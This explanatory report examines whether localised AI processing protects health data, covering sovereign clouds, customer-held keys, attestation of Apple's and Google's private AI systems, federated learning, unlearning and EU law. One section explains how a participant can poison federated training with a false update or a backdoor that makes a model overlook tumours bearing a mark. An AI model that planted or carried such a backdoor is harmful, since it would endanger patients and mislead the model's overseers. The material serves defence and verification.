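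The providers have responded with "sovereign" clouds. Six days after the hearing, Microsoft announced that staff living in Europe would approve and monitor remote access by its engineers elsewhere, and that a tamper-evident log would record each session. It also offered versions of its services that run on customers' premises. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with German operating companies and staff in the EU, and designed it to keep working if it loses contact with the rest of Amazon.

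These measures deal well with administrators and support staff, but the American parent still owns the company. France's SecNumCloud certification limits any single non-European shareholder to 24 percent of a provider and all such shareholders together to 39 percent. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, was set up to offer Microsoft's cloud software to French customers under these rules. An order to Microsoft would then reach a company that does not run the servers. Microsoft still writes the software, so Bleu has to check each update before installing it.

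### What a customer-held key can do

Providers also offer to let customers keep their own encryption keys, and this is the measure that people most often overestimate. In a typical design, the hospital keeps a master key in a device on its own premises, and the cloud provider stores the scans:

1. The provider encrypts each scan with a separate data key. It stores that key beside the scan, locked with the hospital's master key.
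2. To open the scan, the provider's software sends the locked data key to the hospital's device.
3. The device unlocks the data key and sends it back.
4. The software decrypts the scan in its own memory and works on it.

If the hospital disconnects the device that holds the master key, nobody can open the stored scans, not even a provider that has received a court order. But from the fourth step until the job ends, the scan is readable in the memory of a machine that the provider runs. An AI system that reads new scans all day would therefore have readable scans in that memory all day, whereas an archive that the hospital opens twice a year would almost always be locked.

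Some providers let the customer supply a master key but store it in their own key service. The customer can revoke the key, but the provider's system holds everything needed to open the files. Providers often advertise both designs as customer-controlled encryption, so a hospital has to ask where the master key is and who can make the device use it.

### A vendor's rack on the hospital's floor

When the hospital uses one of Amazon's Outposts racks, it provides the room, power and locks. Amazon owns, monitors, repairs and updates the rack, which stays connected to one of Amazon's ordinary data-centre regions. For a hospital in Prague, that region might be Frankfurt. If the connection fails, programs that are already running continue, but staff can't start new ones in the usual way. Encryption keys normally stay in Amazon's key service in that region.

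Backups are easy to overlook. By default, snapshots of the rack's disks go to storage in the connected region unless the hospital configures the rack to keep them locally. A Czech hospital that left the default in place could analyse every scan in Prague and still store a copy of each one in Frankfurt. This would break a rule that confined the records to one building, even though the copies would stay in the EU.

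Amazon states that its Nitro server hardware gives its staff no way to log in to a customer's virtual machines or read their memory. If so, an engineer can't simply look at a scan, and an order to Amazon would reach less data. But Amazon writes and updates the Nitro software, so the hospital still depends on the company to maintain this restriction, and proving that it has done so is a separate technical problem.

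A hospital could instead manage the node itself and take only updates from the vendor, or have no continuing vendor involvement. The table compares who could read the raw scans in each case, assuming the vendor is foreign.

| Who might read the scans | Vendor manages the node | Hospital manages it, vendor supplies updates | Hospital runs it independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineers | Yes, unless hardware or keys shut them out | Only in sessions the hospital opens, or in files it sends to support | No |
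| Someone who tampers with an update | Yes, if the update reaches the node | Yes, if the hospital installs it and the node can send data out | Possible through outside software the hospital uses |
| A foreign authority, through the vendor | Yes, if the vendor can obtain readable data | Mainly files the vendor already holds | No vendor to order |
| The hospital's own administrators | Often, depending on the vendor's design | Yes | Yes |
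| Domestic authorities with a valid order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle arrangement provides most of the benefit if the hospital blocks outbound connections and tests updates before installing them. It suits AI reasonably well, because a hospital can download an open-weight model once and run it for years without contacting the developer. Some closed models can also run offline. Since 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models on servers that customers can run without an internet connection.

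Full independence is harder than the last column makes it look, because nobody writes all their own software. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a free compression program used by many Linux systems. A contributor had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer before adding it. An independent hospital would have to find and fix such problems without a vendor's help.

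### The people in the building

Keeping a foreign vendor out leaves the hospital's own staff with more power over the data. The Haga hospital in The Hague was fined €460,000 in 2019 after dozens of employees, all logging in from inside the hospital, opened a well-known patient's file without a medical reason.

Negligence can do even more damage. The Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo ran its own patient-record system and left the database reachable from the internet without adequate protection. A hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients, including therapists' notes, and in October 2020 tried to extort money from the company and then from individual patients. Vastaamo's data had stayed in Finland under Finnish control, but a competent foreign cloud provider would probably have protected them better.

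An AI developer also takes a risk by putting a closed model on the hospital's server, because an administrator there may be able to copy the weights. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to insist on managing the node themselves, which would give them back the access the hospital was trying to deny them.

A local node also makes the data easier for the local government to reach. In 2018 Apple moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to a Chinese company, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, to comply with Chinese law, and began storing the encryption keys in China as well. Chinese authorities who wanted the contents of an account could then use their own legal system instead of having to go through the American one. Whether a localisation rule protects people therefore depends partly on whether they have more to fear from the local government or a foreign one.

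A hospital can limit its own administrators by requiring two of them to approve any bulk copy, and by sending the access log to a machine that neither controls. Trusted execution environments are meant to shut out even an administrator with full privileges. But their protection relies on secrets built into the processor, and the main designs come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American. A European hospital that uses one of these designs to guard against its own staff is again trusting a foreign company, in this case the chip's manufacturer.

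## Evidence that a node did what its operator claims

Suppose a regulator asks the hospital in Prague to prove that no scan has ever left its workstation. Even an honest assurance from the hospital is not enough, because operators can be wrong about their own systems, as TikTok was about where it stored European data. The hospital can list every message it knows the workstation sent, but that doesn't prove there were no others.

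### Network logs

A firewall between the hospital and the internet can log the time, destination and size of every connection. Suppose the workstation handles 200 chest scans a day at 300 megabytes each, or 60 gigabytes, and the log shows 2 megabytes going out. This is good evidence that nobody uploaded the scans through that firewall, because not even one would fit. But 200 names and diagnoses at 50 bytes each take up only 10 kilobytes, which would fit easily. Encryption usually hides the contents of messages, so someone reading the log can't tell a list of patients from a routine check for updates.

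The log also covers only permitted traffic on one route, so it can't rule out other channels. A technician could plug in a mobile modem or carry away a disk. The people-counting devices in Cambridge had a Wi-Fi connection for debugging as well as their official radio link.

Operators can also limit which destinations a program may contact. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed such limits for Private AI Compute, which runs Google's larger models on data from people's phones. They looked at more than 370 services that the system's main components could contact and found few obvious privacy problems. The limits make accidental leaks less likely, but Google's team acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore them. A hospital gets better protection from a separate firewall, because a compromised workstation can't change the firewall's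 rules.

### Tamper-evident logs

An operator can edit an ordinary log before handing it over. A tamper-evident log reveals such edits by using *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from data. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. The police video system that Grambow and colleagues designed links its log entries with hashes.

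Large public logs usually arrange the fingerprints in a tree. The log's operator computes a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, repeats this with the results until one is left, and signs it. To check that an entry is in a log of about a million, a phone needs only 20 other fingerprints, or about 640 bytes. The phone combines them with the entry's own fingerprint, level by level, and compares the result with the signed one.

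A dishonest operator could still show the regulator one version of the log and everyone else another. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes two remedies. Readers or independent witnesses can compare the versions they have seen, or trusted code in protected hardware can maintain the log. For Google's federated computations, Eichner and colleagues use Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit, so Google does not control the record.

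None of this helps detect an event that nobody recorded. If the workstation uploads a scan without logging the upload, the log still passes every check. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure* relies on the surrounding system to ensure that all relevant events reach the log.

### Published source and reproducible builds

Someone has to read the workstation's software to find out whether it could upload a scan without recording it. Programmers write readable source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary that the computer runs. Publishing the source code proves little if the hospital runs a binary compiled from different code.

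A *reproducible build* links source code to the operator's binary. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same binary, byte for byte, and can compare its fingerprint with that of the operator's binary. Many ordinary builds aren't reproducible for harmless reasons, such as a compiler that inserts the current time. *Sharing without Showing* (2024) describes a system in which each user can compile the code and check that it matches the running program before sending any data. Most people would probably rely on a few experts to do this for them.

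Experts can also miss malicious code. The back door in XZ Utils was in publicly available files for about five weeks before Andres Freund investigated slow logins and found it. Even a reproducible binary doesn't show that the operator is running it.

### Remote attestation, step by step

*Remote attestation* provides that missing evidence through a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running. The details vary between manufacturers, but a typical procedure has five steps:

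1. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. Engineers call this a measurement.
2. The software in the protected area of the processor (the trusted execution environment) creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one there.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement and the public key. It uses a signing key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
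4. The verifier, which could be a phone, checks the signature and compares the measurement with a public list of approved software.
5. If both are in order, the phone encrypts its data with the public key. Only the measured software on that machine can decrypt them.

The phone gets its evidence before it releases any data. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system in which each device also checks the program's parameters. This matters because a program meant to protect privacy by adding noise won't do so if someone has set the noise to zero.

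The software that checks the evidence can also be faulty. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes a way to package that software so that it works with many kinds of hardware, but concedes that an approved but faulty component can still produce false results for its own platform.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation for the servers that handle requests too hard for an iPhone. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of the system, the phone sends data only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public, append-only log. The servers have no remote login, and only logs and metrics that Apple specified in advance can leave them. Restarting a server destroys the keys to its data disk. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.

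Apple also promises to publish every production binary within 90 days of the release entering the log. Until then, phones could send data to software that no outsider has examined. The log would still prevent Apple from later denying that it had approved the release.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examined the software on Macs and iPhones and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. But Apple publishes only part of the source code, and the builds are not reproducible, so outsiders can't confirm that the published source matches the binaries.

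The researchers also tested how Apple's servers treat the tokens that show a device may use the service. Apple's published code checks a token's signature, but the live servers accepted a token whose signature the researchers had blanked out. A "one-time" token worked two to five times. The researchers did not gain access to other people's requests this way, and an attacker would still have needed a valid token of another kind. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the checks. An auditor who read only the source code would have believed the signature check was active, so the evidence has to cover a program's settings as well as its code.

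Dittmar and colleagues also found that the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests. That fits Apple's promise to store nothing, but a server that stored requests and never used them would give the same answers.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, Nvidia's AI chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, which makes it harder for one dishonest manufacturer to forge the evidence. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines, which outsiders can inspect. Apple alone still decides which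 software its devices will trust.

### Two Google systems

Google's Private AI Compute gives outsiders less to check. According to *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google compares the servers' attestations with its internal reference values and gives a secret key to the servers that pass. A phone trusts any server that can show it controls this key. Google publishes fingerprints of the servers' binaries, but in November 2025 it was only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

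Google hired the security company NCC Group, which also monitored TikTok's controls, to review the design. NCC Group consultants Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days on the review and reported 11 findings, none of which they rated above medium risk. They concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee. But Google as an organisation could authorise a modified server that copies user data, and only Google and the auditors it admits could check for this.

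The consultants also had to take much on trust. They worked remotely and lacked the permissions to test directly whether a crash would save users' data, so Google staff shared a screen, crashed the programs and showed that no memory dump appeared. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform that isolates some of the servers.

Google's newer federated learning system for its Gboard keyboard is much more open. Phones encrypt their training data and tie it to a policy that names the only programs allowed to process it. A key server, which also runs in attested hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. The policy contains the full text of the training program, and phones accept a policy only if it is in a public log. Daly and colleagues report that the software that runs the program is open source and has reproducible builds. Outsiders can therefore read how the program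 adds noise and confirm that the keys go only to that program. Under the old system, phone owners could inspect the software on their phones with some effort, but could not verify what the server ran.

If Google could rerun a round of training, it would get several results with different noise, and averaging them would cancel much of the noise. The key server therefore records the latest release, and the protected software will not restart from an earlier point. Operators can still load some unpublished settings while the program runs, so auditors have to work out from the code whether any of those settings could weaken the privacy guarantee.

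*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar Google system for statistics. The system lets any outsider verify that all raw and derived data stay in protected hardware and that every released result is differentially private.

The keyboard's training data now leave the phone, so a rule requiring the data to stay there would ban the version of the system that outsiders can check best.

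### Approved code can still keep the data

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is harmless. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* with two programs that process photographs. Both passed the same attestation and log checks and returned identical files for all 27 test photographs. But one also kept a gradient of about 48 kilobytes, from which the researchers recovered a 64-by-64-pixel copy of the photograph almost perfectly. A colour image of that size has 12,288 numbers, which take up 48 kilobytes at four bytes each, so the program had in effect kept the picture in another form.

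The experiment shows that checking only whether a program is on the approved list does not establish what the program does, so somebody has to examine each program before listing it. It is not evidence that Apple keeps anyone's photographs, because it ran on ordinary computers with simulated attestation and the researchers put both programs on the list themselves. Husain and Nguyen recommend restricting what such programs can store and send, and having outsiders verify their behaviour.

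However, companies often refuse to publish their code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes attesting to a property of a secret program, so that users don't have to see the code but would have to trust the audit method.

Attestation also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing keys could sign a false measurement. Anderson and colleagues add that an AI chip's designer could build in a means of extracting data, since the chip has to process unencrypted data. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this but is far too slow for modern AI models.

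The protections have flaws. Google Cloud recorded vulnerabilities in Intel's version in February 2026 and in AMD's in April, so verifiers have to reject machines with outdated firmware. Researchers with physical access to a machine have also defeated such protections, which matters most for nodes in other people's buildings.

An edge node's attestation does not show whether the operator copied the data before they reached the node. In a hospital, the scanner sends images to the attested workstation over a cable the hospital controls. The hospital could send a second copy to an ordinary computer, and the workstation's attestation would still be accurate. Apple's servers do not have this problem because the iPhone holds the data first and sends them only after checking the server. The scanner could protect the images by encrypting each one with the workstation's attested key, but the regulator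 would then have to check the scanner's software too.

### Where the machine is

Attestation alone does not prove where a machine is. After Apple's expansion, a developer asked on the company's forum what evidence would show where a given request had been processed, and whether apps with regulated users could rely on Apple to keep requests in one region (*Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*).

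Response time provides some evidence of where a node is. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose a regulator's computer in Prague sends the node a random number, and the node signs it with a key that can't leave the chip and sends it back. If the round trip takes at most 2 milliseconds, the node is within 200 kilometres, which rules out Singapore but not Dresden, across the border. Signing also takes time. If a node in the next room takes 5 milliseconds to answer, a regulator who doesn't know how long the signing took can conclude only that the node is within 500 kilometres, an area that includes Berlin, Munich and Vienna.

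An inspector could record each chip's identity and the building it is in, and a verifier could check the attestation against that register. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) concerns this kind of assurance that a protected virtual machine is running in a particular data centre. The register is accurate only until someone moves a machine, and the processor's location does not show where copies of the data have gone.

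### On-site inspection

Inspectors can find a second cable, a modem or an extra disk that does not appear in any log, and the GDPR lets regulators demand access to an organisation's premises and equipment. The prospect of an inspection can also lead an operator to check its own claims. In April 2010 Google said that its Street View cars did not collect the contents of Wi-Fi traffic. After Hamburg's data-protection authority asked to examine what the cars had recorded, Google checked and found that they had been collecting fragments of people's internet traffic for years.

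An inspection shows only how a system behaves that day. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. A node could similarly stop its uploads when someone connects test equipment. Inspectors can make this harder by arriving unannounced and comparing the software on the disk with a published build.

Inspection works best for a small number of machines. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory and checks the server again at the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process. A city with 1,000 cameras would have to rely on samples. If someone had altered 10 of the cameras, inspecting 50 at random would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. Raising the chance to 95 percent would require inspecting about 260.

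The table compares how well each kind of evidence would reveal that the claim "raw data never left" is false.

| What actually happened | Network log | Attestation, with code that outsiders can read and rebuild | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The node uploaded whole scans through the firewall | Probably reveals it | Reveals that the program can do this, if someone reads the code | May miss it on the day |
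| The node hid a few details in permitted messages | Probably misses it | Reveals it only if a reader notices the code | Probably misses it |
| Someone copied the images before they reached the node | Reveals it only if the copy passed through the firewall | Misses it | Reveals it if the equipment is still there |
| The operator replaced the program after an audit | Reveals it only if the traffic changed | Reveals it at the next check | Reveals it only on a return visit |
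| The node was in another country | Weak evidence at best | Misses it without separate location evidence | Reveals it |

### Masked updates can hide false ones

In federated learning, the server also needs evidence about the nodes, because a node can send a false model update. Secure aggregation makes false updates harder to detect because it masks every node's update.

Suppose 100 hospitals train the toy model of hospital stays, each hospital counts equally, and 99 of them arrive at a weight of 0.42. The last one wants the shared weight to be 0.90, so it sends 48.42:

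$$\frac{99 \times 0.42 + 48.42}{100} = 0.90$$

A server that could read each update would reject 48.42 immediately. With secure aggregation, it can read only the average, 0.90, and even if that looks wrong, it can't identify the hospital responsible. Secure aggregation also hides the source of honest mistakes, such as a hospital recording growths in millimetres instead of centimetres.

Many defences against malicious updates compare the nodes' updates and discard the outliers, which requires access to the individual updates. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that differences between the nodes' data make these attacks worse, because an attacker can exploit skewed updates. A hospital with unusual patients may also look like an attacker, and discarding its updates would remove the data that the group most lacked.

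The server could add up the updates in groups of ten, which would narrow the search to ten hospitals but hide each honest update among fewer others. Or, if the hospitals trust the chip's manufacturer, attested hardware could inspect every update and release only the total. Nodes can also attest to their own training software. Daly and colleagues cite OpenFL, an Intel system in which the server checks what code a node ran before using its update. This check prevents a node from changing the training program, but not from running it on false data.

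### Proofs that an update is within limits

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a node show the server that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing anything else about the number. The node first sends a *commitment*, which hides the number from the server and prevents the node from changing it later. The node then proves that the number is within an agreed range and is the same one it added to the masked total.

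A node can prove that a hidden number lies within a range by writing it in binary and committing to each digit separately. It then proves that every digit is either 0 or 1 and that together the digits make up the hidden number. With eight digits, that number can't exceed 255.

If the hospitals in the example had to prove that their weights were between 0 and 1, the dishonest one could raise the average only from 0.42 to about 0.426. Ten dishonest hospitals could raise it to 0.478.

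Such proofs are practical for small updates. In 2023 Bell and colleagues reported that their ACORN system could handle an update of 250,000 sixteen-bit numbers with less than 80 seconds of computing per node. The proofs added about 10 percent to the data sent. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, Google's smallest keyboard model, with 2.4 million, would take up to 13 minutes per update. An adapter with 15 million weights would take up to 80 minutes, which a hospital server could manage overnight. The 31-billion-weight Gemma could take almost four months.

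An update within the limits can still be false. A hospital could send 0.90 instead of 0.42, or train the model to overlook tumours on any scan with a particular mark. A stronger proof would show that the node calculated its update correctly from a fixed set of records. Researchers built such a proof in 2024 for an image model with 10 million weights, but proving a single training step on 16 images took more than ten minutes, so 5,000 steps would take over a month. *Attestable Audit* concludes that zero-knowledge proofs do not scale to the programs it is meant for.

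### Whether the data were genuine

Even a proof of the whole training run would not show that the records were real. A hospital could invent 2,000 patients, train on them as agreed and produce a valid proof of that training.

Signing the data at the source would help. Husain and Nguyen describe Apple Reference Image, a system in which the camera sensor signs each raw frame with a key that, according to Apple, never leaves the sensor. A CT scanner could sign its images too, and the signatures would be good evidence that the images came from that machine. But a camera can take a genuine photograph of a fake picture on a screen, and a scanner's signature does not verify the diagnosis or length of stay that staff typed in afterwards. Someone has to check those by comparing a sample of the training records with the patients' files, which means letting another person see the raw data.

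## What rules on AI developers require beyond keeping data local

Even if a hospital can prove that no scan ever left its workstation, it still needs legal grounds to train a model on the scans and a way to respond to patients who want their data deleted. If the model helps to diagnose people, someone also has to show that the training data were good enough. Local processing makes some of these duties easier and others harder.

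### A lawful basis

Local training still needs a legal basis at each node, as AEPD notes. Patients had their scans taken for treatment, so using the scans to train a developer's product is a new purpose. Even if the workstation stays in the building, the hospital can use this health data only with both a ground under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9, such as explicit consent or research that national law permits.

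Where data is processed can still affect which legal grounds are available. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets a hospital reuse its own patients' records for medical research and quality assurance without their consent, but generally forbids sharing the personal data with third parties. A German hospital that trains a model locally may therefore have a legal basis that it would lose by sending the scans to a developer. The project would have to qualify as research, which is uncertain for a commercial product.

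The developer may need a legal basis too, even if it never receives a scan. In Wirtschaftsakademie (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook page was jointly responsible with Facebook for processing visitors' data, although the operator received only anonymous statistics. A developer that chooses the purpose of the training, the model and the data fields has at least as much influence over the processing as that operator had. *AI and federated learning*, a favourable account of the method by the law firm Hogan Lovells, acknowledges that joint responsibility may arise.

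The European Commission wanted to give AI developers a clearer legal basis for using personal data. According to Barczentewicz, its proposed Article 88c would have recognised AI development as a possible "legitimate interest" and given people an unconditional right to object. The member governments' May 2026 draft moved most of the wording into a recital and dropped that right. Even under the Commission's proposal, a hospital would still have needed an exception under Article 9 to use health data.

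### Deleting a record does not delete its effect

Local storage makes requests for access easier to answer. When a patient asks for a copy of a scan, the hospital knows where it is and whose it is. A developer that holds only combined updates could not identify the patient from them.

Erasure is harder because deleting a patient's record does not remove its influence on a shared model already trained on it. Hogan Lovells state that if a patient withdraws consent, "only the local site is affected," but that is true only of the stored record. In the toy model of hospital stays, hospital A's weight of 0.50 and hospital B's 0.10 gave a shared weight of 0.42. If B leaves and deletes all its files, the shared weight remains 0.42, whereas a model trained without B would have a weight of 0.50.

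The server could subtract B's contribution after one round, but not after many, because A began its second round from 0.42 rather than 0.50, so A's later updates also reflect B's patients. If the group used secure aggregation, the server never saw B's update and has nothing to subtract. Keeping every hospital's old updates would make erasure easier, but it would also create a store of files from which attackers can reconstruct records.

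The dependable remedy is to retrain from the beginning without the deleted data. *Federated unlearning* covers cheaper methods that try to reach roughly the same model. Chen and Shu (2026), in *Lethe*, compared twelve of them with full retraining on medical images. These are results for four methods when one hospital's data had to be forgotten:

| Method | How it works | Accuracy on remaining hospitals' blood-cell images (retraining: 0.604) | Trace left, blood cells | Trace left, bowel polyps | Speed compared with retraining |
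|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Trains the model to do worse on the deleted data | 0.073 | Not given | 0.769 | 22 times faster |
| FedEraser | Corrects and replays stored updates | 0.651 | 0.557 | 0.505 | Slower |
| FedRecovery | Subtracts part of the past changes and adds noise | 0.615 | 0.572 | 0.770 | 15 times faster |
| FedQUIT | Retrains the model to imitate a less informed one | 0.614 | 0.455 | 0.608 | 24 times faster |

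The "trace" is the result of a membership inference attack on the deleted images, where 0.5 is ideal. FedQUIT did well in the blood-cell test but left a trace of the deleted images in the polyp test. FedEraser left almost no trace in the polyp test, but in the blood-cell test it took longer than retraining, even though it is meant to be faster.

Accuracy is a poor test of whether a model has forgotten data. Before unlearning, the polyp model scored 0.570 on the departing hospital's images, and a model retrained without that hospital scored 0.557. The scores were close because both models had learned what polyps look like from the other hospitals' images. A developer could show a regulator almost the same accuracy figures whether or not it had removed the data. An individual patient can also learn little from the comparison, because Chen and Shu simulated patient withdrawals by removing a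 random tenth of each hospital's images.

Unlearning methods with a mathematical guarantee look better. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly trained a model, applied an unlearning method and tried to guess which batches of data it had removed. Their tests measure ε, which here limits how far the result can differ from a model that never used the data. Two methods with guarantees passed. For methods without guarantees, they often found that ε had to be above 50, which is too high to be a meaningful limit. One method that passed, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier version of the model and continues training without the deleted data. Its proof covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step. None of these tests involved federated learning.

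The patient also has no easy way to check that a model has forgotten their record. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) rejects the distance between two models' weights as a test of forgetting, partly because retraining is random and gives a somewhat different model each time. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) found that none of eleven methods for language models combined good forgetting, preserved performance, low leakage and a verifiable result. A signal strong enough to prove that a record is gone may also reveal that it was once there. The paper proposes showing the signal to an auditor with access to the model's internals and hiding it from ordinary users.

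The law does not always require erasure. If the finished model is anonymous, it holds no personal data to erase, and the GDPR has an exception for research that erasure would seriously impair. If the model was trained unlawfully, however, the EDPB's opinion on AI models allows authorities to order its deletion as a last resort. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete models it had developed with users' photos.

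### Data quality that nobody can see in one place

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data standards for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software and AI in many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, a copy of the text as amended in July 2026, the training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. The developer must look for and correct biases that could harm health, violate fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination.

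These duties apply later than planned. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Part of Article 10 may never apply in full to AI in products, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) directs the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection and can replace some of the duties.

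In some respects Article 10 suits federated learning. A combination of datasets can meet the standard even if no single one does, so a small hospital with few elderly patients can join a group that has many. The European Commission's *Recital 69* supports bringing algorithms to the data, though the data-governance requirements still apply. Under another recital, according to Mishcon de Reya, the requirement for complete and error-free data should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques.

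But someone still has to check the data. The AEPD and the EDPS point out that in federated learning nobody can compare one source's records with another's or examine the training data as a whole. Suppose one hospital counts the day of admission as part of a patient's stay and another does not. Each hospital's records are consistent, and the mismatch appears only when someone compares them. *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes* (Lieftink, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the same concern from interviews with 14 experts, who saw real benefits in federated learning but expected data to be harder to check at the source.

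AEPD suggests several partial remedies:

- The server asks each site for summary statistics and compares them. A method called private set intersection can also find entries that two datasets share without exchanging the datasets.
- The server adds one site's update to the shared model and checks whether the predictions improve.
- The server measures how far training at a site moved the model's weights, although researchers disagree about whether a large movement is a good sign.
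- The sites agree on how to convert, sample and scale their data, and rebalance them until they are similar enough to start training.

The first two remedies favour hospitals whose patients resemble those at other hospitals, even though Article 10 requires representative data. The server must also read an individual site's update to test it, which secure aggregation prevents.

Bias checks have a similar problem with small numbers. Suppose a model misses 10 percent of tumours in most patients but 20 percent in one ethnic group, and each of ten hospitals has 12 patients with tumours from that group. At each hospital, the model would be expected to miss about one tumour at the normal rate and about two at the doubled rate, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all ten hospitals, the expected numbers are 12 and 24, which is hard to explain by chance. The hospitals can add up their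 counts through secure aggregation without sharing any records. This works for every check planned in advance, but it does not help an analyst who needs to look through the missed scans to find out what they have in common.

Local processing helps developers meet one of the AI Act's conditions for using sensitive data. The new Article 4a lets them use data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only if no other party receives or accesses it. They must also show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and delete the sensitive data afterwards. The 2026 amendments extended this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, so a hospital can check such a system for bias using its own patients' data. A developer that collected ethnicity data from ten hospitals for the same check would have difficulty meeting the condition on access.

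### The public summary of training content

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, to publish a summary of the content used to train the model. A model that only finds tumours on scans would probably not count as general-purpose.

Local processing makes little difference to this duty because the summary covers data from every stage of training, wherever the training took place. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to identify large public datasets, but lets them describe a private dataset from a third party in general terms if its existence is not publicly known. Providers must also disclose whether they trained on data from users' interactions with their products, and which products. This disclosure excludes customer data that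 a provider used to adapt a model to a specific purpose. The mandatory sections also exclude text that a user types into a finished model, unless the model learns from it.

A reader of the summary can therefore learn that a company trained on chatbot conversations, but not whose conversations, in which country or on what kind of node. The EU's AI Office checks whether the provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether a particular work was in the training data.

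Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five published summaries as of 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, so the count is weak evidence of compliance since then. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, and the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

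### Answering regulators

Article 74 of the AI Act entitles market regulators to full access to the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system, including by remote connection, where they need it for their work. A developer that trained its system centrally can open its database to them, but one that used federated learning does not have the data, so it needs contracts that oblige every participating hospital to give the regulator access. If a hospital refuses, shuts down or deletes its records on schedule, the developer may be unable to answer a regulator's question about the system.

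Data-protection regulators also expect an assessment before training starts. The ICO, writing for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, advises organisations to consider what an attacker could learn from gradients, single updates or changes in the model over time. It recommends a "motivated intruder" test to check whether a determined outsider could identify someone.

### The European Health Data Space

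Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which set up the European Health Data Space, is built around a related design. It requires hospitals and other data holders to make health data available for approved purposes, including research and training medical AI. A researcher applies to a national *health data access body* for a permit and then works on the data inside a *secure processing environment*, a controlled computer system that logs every access. The body reviews whatever the researcher wants to download and may release only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics.

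A localisation rule requires the access bodies to store and process the personal data in the EU or in a country with an EU adequacy decision. The environment need not be in the hospital, which usually sends it a copy of the records, although member states can let some trusted holders provide their own environments. The raw data therefore usually leave the hospital but stay in a place that a public body supervises.

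This arrangement solves some of the problems of federated learning. Because the environment can bring together records from several hospitals, a researcher can find duplicates, compare definitions and look through the cases a model got wrong. A regulator can also inspect one environment more easily than fifty hospitals. However, the arrangement puts more sensitive data in one place, which would make a successful break-in much worse.

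The law entered into force in March 2025. Most of its rules on research access apply from 26 March 2029, but those for some data, including genomic and clinical trial data, apply from March 2031.

Critics object that patients must opt out instead of being asked for consent. The campaign network EDRi argued for consent while the law was under negotiation. A patient can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but permits that an access body has already granted remain valid, and member states can override an opt-out for some public purposes. Researchers in Finland, which has run a similar national system since 2020, have complained about that system's cost and delays.

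The output check may be the weakest point for AI. An employee can look at a table and delete a cell that describes only two patients, but nobody can check a million model weights this way. A model can be taken out only if it counts as non-personal, which is as hard to decide here as for any other trained model. In 2022, the British project GRAIMATTER recommended running attacks on trained models before releasing them from such environments. Without staff who can do this, access bodies will have to either reject useful models or release ones they have not properly checked.

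### Three hospitals and a US developer

Suppose hospitals in Munich, Chennai and Boston train a model to find lung tumours on CT scans. The developer is American and never receives the scans. Such a group could make seven promises, each of which needs evidence and someone to check it.

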